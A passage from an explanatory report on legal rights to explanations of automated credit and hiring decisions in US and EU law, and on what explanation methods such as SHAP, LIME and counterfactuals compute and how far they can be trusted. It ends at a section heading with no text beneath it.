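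The objection to the exemption is stronger than the argument about disparities, because the exemption explicitly treats some discrimination more leniently than other discrimination. The argument about disparities would reach much further and, if it fully succeeded, might prevent a state from requiring even a search among models that ignore race. But the Supreme Court accepted race-neutral remedies in *Inclusive Communities*. In 2024 it also declined to review a ruling that let a selective Virginia high school adopt race-neutral admissions criteria partly to increase diversity, although declining a case sets no precedent.

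The court hasn't addressed any of these arguments. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved the parties' agreement to pause the case. Colorado may not investigate or enforce the law for any violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covers the replacement law, which the state enacted on May 14 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). xAI has 28 days to file its request once Colorado adopts final rules. Those rules were still in draft on October 26, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the state to give businesses at least another year to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

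## What the law means by an explanation

The example lender refused 340 people in group B, and each of them could demand some kind of explanation under either US or EU law. But legislators and courts use "explanation" to mean at least four different things, and a company can supply one without supplying the others.

### Four things called an explanation

Transparency about a system means giving everyone the same information. A lender might disclose that it uses a model, what data the model draws on and how often its predictions are wrong. An applicant could read all of this and still not know why the lender turned her down.

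Interpretability is a property of the model, and it may do little for the applicant, who may lack the training to follow the calculation and may never see it. Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that banks often choose simple models that are accurate enough, and use that simplicity mainly to improve the models rather than to inform customers.

Computer scientists call an explanation of a single output, such as one person's score, a local explanation. A global explanation describes how the model weighs its inputs across all cases. The main factors can differ between the two. Income might carry half the weight in the model overall, for example, while a missed payment decides a particular application.

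A justification gives reasons why the decision was acceptable under the lender's own policy and the law. It has to cover more than the score, because people at the lender also chose the cutoff and decided which data the model could use.

### A true explanation that justifies nothing

Suppose a lender's model starts every applicant at 0.80 and adds or subtracts an amount for each input. One applicant's income raises her score by 0.03 and her debts lower it by 0.04. Late payments by her contacts on a social network lower it by another 0.15. Her final score is 0.64, below the cutoff of 0.70. Those numbers are a complete and accurate explanation. Without the information about her contacts, she would have scored 0.79 and received the loan.

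In the EU, this explanation would show that the lender broke the law. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess applicants using relevant information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and it rules out social networks as a source.

Suppose the lender writes instead that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. That is a lawful ground, and a loan officer might have given it, but it had almost nothing to do with the decision. Without the deduction for her debts, she would have scored 0.68, and the lender would still have refused her.

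Górski argues that consumers need justifications, and that lenders who give only technical explanations comply with the law only on paper. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the case they make for it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, but nobody expects her to report her mood or brain activity. If she relied on an expert witness, she can't simply write that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency's score should face similar expectations.

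The law gives some support to treating an explanation as a justification. Guidelines endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities say that a company should explain why the data it used are pertinent and why the resulting profile is relevant to the decision. According to Górski, Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require companies to justify automated decisions.

His evidence that technical explanations fail is narrower. In studies he conducted with colleagues, lawyers were unsure what to make of passages that explanation methods had highlighted as important. Tax lawyers found such explanations unlike anything they normally work with. This is good evidence against sending people the raw output of an explanation method. But the participants weren't rejected borrowers, and the studies don't show that a rejected borrower would find an accurate account in plain words useless.

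A bigger difficulty is that discrimination law often depends on the context of discovery, meaning how the decision was actually reached. In an American disparate-treatment case, a worker can win by showing that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. If the law accepted any persuasive reason, employers with something to hide would benefit most. Górski himself mentions *Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing although the vendor kept its formula secret. The court was satisfied partly because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The defendant got a justification for his sentence but never learned how the company had calculated his score.

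Górski suggests that large language models could write justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to catch invented facts. This worsens the problem, because a language model can write a plausible defense of almost any refusal. But the proposal starts from the technical explanation, and a stricter version would answer the objection by accepting a lender's justification only if its reasons were the ones that determined the decision. The applicant in the example would then learn about her contacts' late payments, and the lender would have to defend using them, which it couldn't do.

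### American notices give causes

The US credit rules treat an explanation as a statement of what caused the decision. A lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards.

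The official commentary on the rules requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons it actually relied on, even when an applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is sufficient. In the social network example, a lender under these rules would have to mention the contacts' late payments but wouldn't have to justify using them.

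The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. To choose which reasons to give, a lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who barely passed. The two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same person, and the commentary allows either.

In a 2022 circular on AI, the CFPB stated that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for refusing credit. In a second circular in 2023, it added that lenders can't just pick the closest reason from the bureau's sample form. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague a reason.

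The CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so the two circulars may no longer represent its enforcement policy. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because that requirement is in the statute and circulars only interpret the law. A lender that can't say why its model refused someone would have trouble complying even without CFPB guidance on AI.

Outside lending, federal law generally requires less explanation. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer or landlord who turns someone down because of a consumer report must identify the company that supplied it, but neither has to explain its own reasoning. The applicant can get a copy of the report and dispute errors. Welfare recipients have more protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the Constitution entitles them to notice of the reasons before the government cuts off their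 benefits.

### The GDPR and the Court of Justice

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, applies in every sector to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions only with the person's explicit consent, under a law that authorizes them, or when they are necessary for a contract. The person can generally ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

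Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person request "meaningful information about the logic involved," along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. A company normally has a month to answer. Scholars argued for years about whether "meaningful information" meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular decision. The words "explanation of the decision" appear only in the regulation's preamble, which isn't binding.

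Two rulings have settled much of the argument. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that Article 22 didn't apply to it because the bank had made the decision. This would have left her with nobody to ask, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The ruling doesn't cover cases in which a score is only one consideration among several, and it doesn't specify how heavily the company must rely on the score.

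The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The Court held that she had a genuine right to an explanation. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from Europe's main federation of consumer groups, quotes the central passage, which requires the company to explain in a concise and intelligible form "the procedure and principles" that produced the actual result.

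A company does not meet this standard by handing over a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not require companies to use one.

The company had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court said a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's rights. A country cannot make a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access, as Austrian law had done.

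National courts were more cautious before *Dun & Bradstreet*. In the German and Austrian cases Górski describes, people asked for source code or exact formulas, and the courts generally let companies disclose only the categories of data and the main factors. A Dutch appeals court and an Austrian one went further and required companies to reveal only how their systems weighed factors overall. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, such an answer is hard to defend because the customer is entitled to know how the company arrived at her own result, but source code remains largely protected.

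The Consumer Credit Directive adds a more specific right, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026. The right applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The consumer can request a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also state her view and ask the lender to review the outcome. As Górski points out, the directive still doesn't define "logic," and a lender might answer with anything from a sentence about using AI to a page of equations.

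### Three duties in the AI Act

The AI Act assigns explanation duties to different parties along the supply chain. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must give the deployer information about it. The system must be clear enough for the deployer to understand its output and use it properly, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026). The provider's instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limits and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups, but a job applicant has no right to see them.

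That paper proposes that an explanation method should come with a card stating what its output means and where it can mislead. A bank that buys a scoring model could then understand the explanations the vendor's software produces and pass the caveats on to customers.

Article 14 concerns the people who supervise the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarizes it as requiring a design that lets them understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware that they may trust it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines add that a high-risk system stays in that category when the person placed between it and the decision can't actually overturn its output.

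Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. It covers decisions that a deployer makes based on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those used for hiring, credit, public benefits, and life and health insurance. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

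Because the law refers to "the decision taken", the explanation has to cover more than a score. If an employer's screening tool ranks a candidate 40th and the employer interviews the top 30, the main elements of the decision include the limit of 30 as well as the ranking.

In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian social ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain that legislators deliberately made Article 86 of the AI Act wider than Article 22 of the GDPR, to cover cases where an employee actually reviews the output but tends to defer to it. The *SCHUFA* ruling then extended Article 22, which removed much of the need for a wider Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that Article 86 must still reach further than Article 22, and should cover any use of a system that is capable of substantially influencing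 the outcome.

They also think Article 86 does not apply if a provider has validly classified its system as exempt from the high-risk category. The Act exempts some Annex III systems because they do only minor or preparatory work. But a company that uses a high-risk system can't avoid the duty to explain by saying it relied on the system only for minor tasks.

Article 86 also applies "only to the extent" that other EU law doesn't already provide the right, but how far this limits it is unclear. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring at all, because the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. The wording supports a narrower conclusion, that Article 86 still provides any part of the right that the other law leaves out. For example, an explanation of how a lender processed someone's data might not cover what the loan officer did with the result. Article 86 will probably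 have limited practical effect, according to an opinion piece from the Dutch research program AlgoSoc, because the GDPR right overshadows it.

BEUC reads the article more ambitiously and wants explanations detailed enough to show people whether a company has broken the AI Act, for instance by using badly validated software or leaving out human oversight. It argues that the right to complain to a regulator is ineffective without this information. The preamble partly supports this argument, since it describes the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights. But the article itself requires an explanation of the main elements of one decision, and a court might hesitate to read that as requiring an audit of the whole system.

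### Has Article 86 taken effect?

The amended Act gives no single clear starting date for Articles 13, 14 and 86. Article 113 sets a general starting date of August 2, 2026, with exceptions. One exception postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14, until December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems. None of the exceptions mentions Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2, 2026.

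The law firm Steptoe states as a general principle that the 2026 amendments don't change the starting date of obligations they don't specifically address. August 2, 2026 also matches the original plan. A consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), published before the amendments, gave that date as the start of the right to an explanation.

The article's position in the Act is partly an accident of drafting. Wendehorst and Dorffner report that commentators thought it belonged next to Article 26, which contains the deployer's other main duties. If legislators had put it there, it would have been postponed along with those duties.

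But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which shows which systems could be covered, but the exemption for minor tasks is also postponed. Until that exemption applies, nobody can say for certain which systems on the list are covered.

A transitional rule creates a more serious problem. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, Article 111(2) applies "this Regulation" to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before Chapter III takes effect only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. For Annex III systems, the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) takes the relevant date to be December 2, 2027. Every hiring tool in use today went on the market before then, so on this reading no employer yet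 owes anyone an explanation under Article 86. Many won't owe one afterwards either, unless the design of their tools changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must bring their systems into compliance by August 2, 2030.

SRD describes the exemption as covering the high-risk obligations, so a claimant could argue that it doesn't cover an individual right. The words "this Regulation" make that argument difficult. Two official summaries don't resolve the question because neither addresses Article 86 specifically. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that most of the Act has applied since August and that the rules for Annex III systems start in December 2027. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same start date for those rules.

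The best reading is that Article 86 formally took effect in August 2026 but gives people little or nothing they can enforce before December 2027. A rejected job applicant who wants an explanation now should base her request on the GDPR.

### Colorado and California

Two American states are about to extend the duty to explain decisions well beyond credit. Colorado's 2024 law, which never took effect, would have required a company to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how an AI system contributed and what data it used. Its replacement, SB 26-189, is due to apply from January 1, 2027.

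The new law drops the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which xAI and the Justice Department had challenged. It also drops the risk-management programs and impact assessments that companies would have used to show such care. The remaining duties are mostly about informing individuals. Companies must tell people when they use automated tools in important decisions, explain adverse results, and offer a way to correct wrong data and obtain human review. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply to these decisions, but a company can now satisfy this act without comparing its results across groups.

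How detailed the explanations must be will depend partly on the state's final rules.

California's privacy agency has issued rules for companies that use automated tools for significant decisions, including those about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. Companies must comply by January 1, 2027. Before using a tool, a company must tell people what it is for and how it works. In many cases people can opt out, unless the company lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. If a person asks, the company must also explain the tool's logic, the outcome for that person and how the company used the tool's output.

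Colorado and California differ in which decisions they cover. Colorado's law covers tools that materially influence a decision, even if a person makes it. California's rules apply only when a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if someone who understands the tool's output reviews it along with other information and has the authority to decide differently. This exemption gives employers an incentive to involve a person, which may improve decisions or may just remove the duty to explain them.

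California also lets companies withhold trade secrets, without the case-by-case balancing that the Court of Justice requires. Its privacy law exempts much of the data covered by federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws, so a Californian turned down by a bank will often still depend on the federal notice.

### What the explanations are for

These duties have five main goals. Understanding means that a person knows what happened and roughly why. Contesting means that she can challenge the decision, so she needs to know which facts or rules to dispute. Recourse means that she can get a different decision by changing something within her power, so she needs to know what change would be enough. Detecting discrimination usually also requires information about other people, as the comparison of groups A and B showed. Human oversight requires an explanation that reaches the employee before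 the decision, so a letter to the applicant does not help.

An explanation suited to one goal can therefore fail at another. If a lender tells an applicant that she was refused because of a bankruptcy four years ago, she can check whether the record is correct, but she can't undo the bankruptcy.

In the table, "yes" means a duty is aimed directly at the goal, and "partly" means it may help but doesn't require everything the goal needs.

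| Duty | Understanding | Contesting | Recourse | Detecting discrimination | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit notice, from lender to applicant | Yes | Partly: mainly factual errors | Partly: names factors, not the change needed | Partly: meant to deter it, but shows no group results | No |
| GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22, from company to individual | Yes | Yes | Partly: if the answer describes a change in the data | Partly: may reveal a suspicious factor | Partly: on request, after the decision |
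| Consumer Credit Directive, from lender to consumer | Yes | Yes | Partly: through a review | Partly: may reveal a suspicious factor | Partly: on request |
| AI Act Article 13, from provider to deployer | Deployer only | No | No | Partly: may include performance by group | Yes |
| AI Act Article 14, from provider to the people supervising | Supervisors only | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI Act Article 86, from deployer to affected person | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: may reveal a suspicious factor | Partly: shows what role the system played |
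| Colorado SB 26-189, from company to individual | Yes | Yes | Partly: by correcting data | No | Partly: review after the decision |
| California privacy rules, from company to individual | Yes | Partly: where the company offers an appeal | No | No | Partly: encourages human involvement |

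## What explanation methods compute and how far they can be trusted

A lender can usually find the reasons for a refusal by reading the model if it is simple, but has to run a second program to produce an explanation if it is complicated. The choice of that program and its settings can change the reason an applicant receives, even when the model, the application and the decision stay the same.

A model with two inputs is enough to show how. Suppose each input is either 0 or 1, depending on whether the applicant has a high income and whether she has savings:

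$$\text{score} = 0.2 + 0.3 \cdot \text{income} + 0.1 \cdot \text{savings} + 0.2 \cdot \text{income} \cdot \text{savings}$$

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.55.

| | No savings | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| High income | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Only people with both a high income and savings pass. A high income adds 0.3 to the score of someone without savings and 0.5 for someone with savings, because the last term counts only when both inputs are 1. The applicant in the examples below has neither and scores 0.2.

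### Models a person can read

This model is interpretable because there are only four kinds of applicant and the table gives the score for each. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," and nobody needs another explanation here.

Interpretable models come in several forms. A scorecard adds up points for each answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests and gives a score at the end of each path. A generalized additive model fits a curve for each input that shows how the score changes with that input, then adds up the values from the curves.

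None of these forms guarantees that a person can follow the calculation. A decision tree three questions deep has at most eight endpoints, while one twenty questions deep can have more than a million.

### How SHAP divides up a score

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP to explain models too complicated to read. It uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a reference person's score.

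For example, a reference person with a high income and savings might score 0.8. SHAP changes that person into the applicant one input at a time and records each change in the score. If income changes first, the score drops by 0.5, and removing the savings then lowers it by another 0.1. If savings change first, the score drops by 0.3, and lowering the income then takes off another 0.3. SHAP averages over the two orders, so income gets −0.4 and savings get −0.2, which add up to the full difference of −0.6 between the two people's scores.

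With *n* inputs, the value for input *i* is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*S* runs over every set of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference person's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* change before *i* does. With twenty inputs, each input has more than 500,000 such sets, so software usually estimates the result.

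Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula satisfies three conditions. The values must add up to the difference in scores. An input that is missing from the case must get a value of zero. If a developer changes the model so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its value must not fall.

The applicant could still easily misread the result. She is 0.35 short of approval and sees that her income lowered her score by 0.4, so she might conclude that a higher income would have got her approved. A higher income would have raised her score only to 0.5, and the lender would still have refused her. The 0.4 is an average that includes the larger effect income has for people with savings, and she has none.

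### The reason depends on the comparison

If we compare the same applicant with someone who has savings and a low income, and who scores 0.3, SHAP attributes the entire difference of −0.1 to savings because both have the same income. If we compare the applicant with someone who has a high income and no savings, SHAP attributes the entire difference of −0.3 to income.

In practice, lenders compare an applicant with a group of people rather than one person. *The Explanation Game* (2019) shows that the SHAP values for a group can be broken down into the values for its individual members, so the explanation depends on who is in the group. Suppose that of every 100 applicants, 80 have savings only, 10 have both and 10 have neither. Compared with all applicants, this applicant gets −0.10 for savings and −0.04 for income, so savings is the main reason for her refusal. Compared with the applicants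 who passed, she gets −0.2 for savings and −0.4 for income, so the main reason is income.

The commentary on the US credit rules allows either of two similar comparisons, so a lender could honestly give this applicant either main reason.

Using SHAP also requires choosing how to fill in the inputs it leaves out. The most common version draws their values from the reference group without regard to the other inputs, which can create unlikely people, such as a 20-year-old with a 15-year-old mortgage. Another version draws only values that fit with the known inputs. This avoids such combinations, but it can give weight to an input the model never uses if that input is correlated with one it does use. A notice that listed such an input would give a reason the lender had not relied on.

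Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that the two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, and income and savings are not. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes the general point that there are many Shapley values despite the uniqueness proof, which applies only once someone has defined what it means to leave an input out.

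### Fitting a simpler model nearby

LIME imitates the complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate for people similar to the applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented it as a faithful way to explain the predictions of any classifier. The program makes up variations on the applicant, gets the model's score for each, and gives more weight to the variations closest to her. It then looks for the simple model *g* that best matches the scores:

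$$\min_{g} \; \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big[f(z) - g(z)\big]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the lender's model, *z* is a variation, π is its weight and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

The two-input example has only four variations. If they all count equally and there is no penalty, the best simple model is 0.15 + 0.4·income + 0.2·savings. For someone with a high income and no savings, it gives 0.55, which is just enough for approval, although the lender's model gives 0.5, which is a refusal. If each input that differs from the applicant's halves a variation's weight, the simple model gives about 0.544, which is also a refusal. The person who sets the weights can therefore change what the explanation implies about the lender's decision rule, even though the rule stays the same.

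With more inputs, LIME can only sample the variations, so two runs may produce different explanations for the same person. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

### Finding a change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation gives no weights at all. It describes a different application that the lender would have approved, usually one as close as possible to the real one:

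$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{Y}(x') \neq \hat{Y}(x)$$

Unlike counterfactual fairness, this method changes ordinary inputs and needs no causal model. In the two-input example, a high income alone gives 0.5 and savings alone give 0.3, so the applicant would have needed both. Knowing this would be more useful to her than the SHAP or LIME results, neither of which includes it.

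Most models have many ways to reverse a decision. Someone must choose the distance *d*, which determines whether an extra $5,000 of income counts as a smaller change than an extra $500 of savings. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual in a set of German credit records with 20 inputs. When they tested explanations generated for one model on a second model that had made the same decision, fewer than half still reversed it.

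People also tend to infer more from a counterfactual explanation than it supports. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* describes a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account who learns that $14,000 would have got her the loan. She will probably assume that $16,000 would work too and that the figure will still hold when she is 34, but neither is certain with some widely used types of model.

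### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

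The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. On a neural network trained with the COMPAS data, which has seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on the German credit data, which has more inputs, and was at least as bad for neural networks as for simpler models.

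Researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, the practitioners either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know how to choose.

Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which one is correct usually makes no sense, because each measures something different. That is a fair defense of the mathematics, but it doesn't help a lender that has to list the principal reasons for a refusal when two methods give different lists. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree about them. This would help the lender, but two methods can agree and still both leave out what the applicant needs to know.

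Using only one method doesn't remove the problem, because equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. Suppose "years since first loan" and "age of oldest account" are almost the same for everyone. One version of a lender's model might rely mostly on the first, and a retrained version mostly on the second. A ranking of the inputs is faithful if it reflects this change, stable if it stays the same after retraining, and complete if it always places one input above the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be all three under these conditions. Completeness is the easiest to give up, since the lender can report "length of credit history" as one reason without ranking the two inputs against each other.

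### Would raising this input raise the score?

People often use SHAP values to predict how a model would respond to a change in its input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models these predictions can be no better than random guessing.

Suppose a model's only input is income, and it gives an applicant a score of 0.5 when the average is 0.4. Her income must get a SHAP value of +0.1, because SHAP values have to add up to the difference between her score and the average. The value would be the same whether raising her income from its current level would raise her score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

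The theorem covers every method whose values add up to the difference from a reference and which treats inputs separately when they don't interact. SHAP is one of them. Suppose someone uses the values to test whether a model's score rises or falls with an input. Sensitivity and specificity are the test's success rates on the two kinds of model, each taken in the worst case. The theorem states that:

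$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip already achieves a total of 1. To prove the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behavior near the applicant and change it far away from her, which lets them set the SHAP value to any number.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how real models behave, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals, and changed inputs by up to 10 percent of their range to test the scores. SHAP came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other simple local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they also failed in many cases. All the methods give the right answer for linear models. Many lenders' models are closer to linear than these networks were, but an applicant doesn't know which kind of model her lender uses.

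A better way to find out what a change would do is to make it and run the model again. A lender can find out instantly that the applicant with neither income nor savings would score 0.5 with a high income. Broader questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, for fairly smooth models, about 20,000 runs could be enough to check whether a score is sensitive to small changes in ten inputs, detecting more than 90 percent of the sensitive cases with no false alarms. This takes little computing, but only the lender, or someone the lender gives access to, can run the model.

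### Faithful but empty explanations

If a lender explains a refusal by repeating that the applicant's score was 0.2, the explanation is perfectly faithful to the model but useless. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how much an explanation reveals beyond the decision itself, in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*.

Their method starts with every model the lender might be using. The applicant's score rules out the models that would have given her a different one, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models are less complex as a group, measured by how well the group can fit random data.

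By this standard, SHAP is not informative if the lender might be using a decision tree of any depth. Whatever a tree does on other inputs, some other tree does almost the same and still produces the SHAP values this applicant received. SHAP becomes informative once the applicant knows a limit on the tree's depth. Counterfactual explanations for smooth functions are generally uninformative unless the applicant knows how quickly the score can change. A lender could therefore make its explanations more useful by disclosing such limits. It could also state how far an explanation holds for similar people, which is the idea behind explanation cards.

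Günther and colleagues conclude that without such additions, current explanations are meaningless, and they doubt that Article 86 of the AI Act would accept them. The theorems don't quite support that conclusion, because they concern what an applicant can learn about the model's behavior in general, and she may only want to know about her own case. If a lender truthfully tells her that she would have got the loan with savings of $14,000, she has learned something, even if she can't predict the model's decisions for anyone else. The definition is also all-or-nothing. An explanation counts as informative if it makes the remaining group of models even slightly less complex, so SHAP could qualify for a tree 50 questions deep and still reveal almost nothing.

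### When the lender would rather not explain

Developers often use explanation methods to find faults in their own models, in which case everyone involved wants the most revealing explanation. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. They call the context adversarial for a rejected loan applicant and her lender, because she may use the explanation to challenge the decision, which the lender would prefer to avoid.

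The lender is also free to choose the explanation method, the settings, the reference group and the model itself. In one experiment, two models that agreed on 94 percent of cases had different SHAP explanations for one of those cases. In another, the SHAP explanations of a model that was 96 percent accurate were hard to tell apart from those of a model trained on random labels. Researchers have also shown that providers can deliberately produce misleading explanations.

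Bordt and colleagues argue that no inspector could settle which explanation is right, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. The two-input example partly supports them, since nothing in the formula makes income the single reason for the refusal. But the applicant needed both income and savings, and a lender that told her so would have left nothing out. The freedom to choose an explanation comes largely from the demand for a ranked list. Regulators could reduce that freedom by specifying the comparison a lender must use, or by requiring lenders to disclose which one they chose.

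The researchers also think an inspector who is allowed to run the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly. That is good advice for an inspector, but it doesn't help the applicant, who normally can't run the model and has only the letter.

### The case for using simpler models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a separate explanation can't match a complicated model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people it is wrong about.

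Rudin also denies that complicated models are generally more accurate on tables of meaningful data such as credit or court records. One simple model she gives as an example predicts rearrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County records. It is also easy to object to, because anyone can see that it treats men aged 18 to 20 differently from women of the same age. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs as well.

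Defenders of post-hoc methods point to cases where no interpretable model is as accurate as a complex one. Lundberg and Lee observe that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often hard for even experts to interpret. If a lender has to use a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, it will refuse more good borrowers or make more loans that go bad, and the simpler model can also be less fair. Post-hoc methods also let a company explain a decision without disclosing its whole model, which matters if it treats its scoring rules as trade secrets.

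Much of this disagreement is about facts that a lender can check by training both kinds of model on its own records and comparing them. Under Rudin's proposal, nothing more is required if the simple model performs worse, so the defenders' best cases fall outside it. Her argument is strongest against a company that has never tried the simple model. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to leave less room for manipulation but knew of no research testing them in adversarial settings. A company that builds an interpretable model still chooses its inputs.

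### A ranking for the AI Act

Companies that keep their complicated models have to pick an explanation method. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rank ten such methods in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They read Article 86 as requiring explanations that are faithful, stable and short. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties of this kind, then combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1 that weights faithfulness, robustness and simplicity equally.

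SHAP scored highest for Article 86, at 0.80. Anchors, which looks for a short if-then rule that usually produces the same decision, scored 0.68. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to build a set of rules, scored 0.67. By the same formula, the counterfactual method DiCE also gets 0.67, and LIME gets 0.40. The researchers stress that the scores are relative to the methods they compared and don't prove legal compliance. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature.

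SHAP's lead depends heavily on its perfect 5 for both measures of faithfulness. That rating is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, unless faithfulness means only that the values add up correctly. If SHAP got 3 on both measures instead, its total would fall to 0.67, slightly below Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking held when they changed the legal weights, but they didn't report varying the ratings. They also left out interpretable models used directly to make decisions, so the ranking can't show whether a company would do better with one.

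### Reasons written by language models

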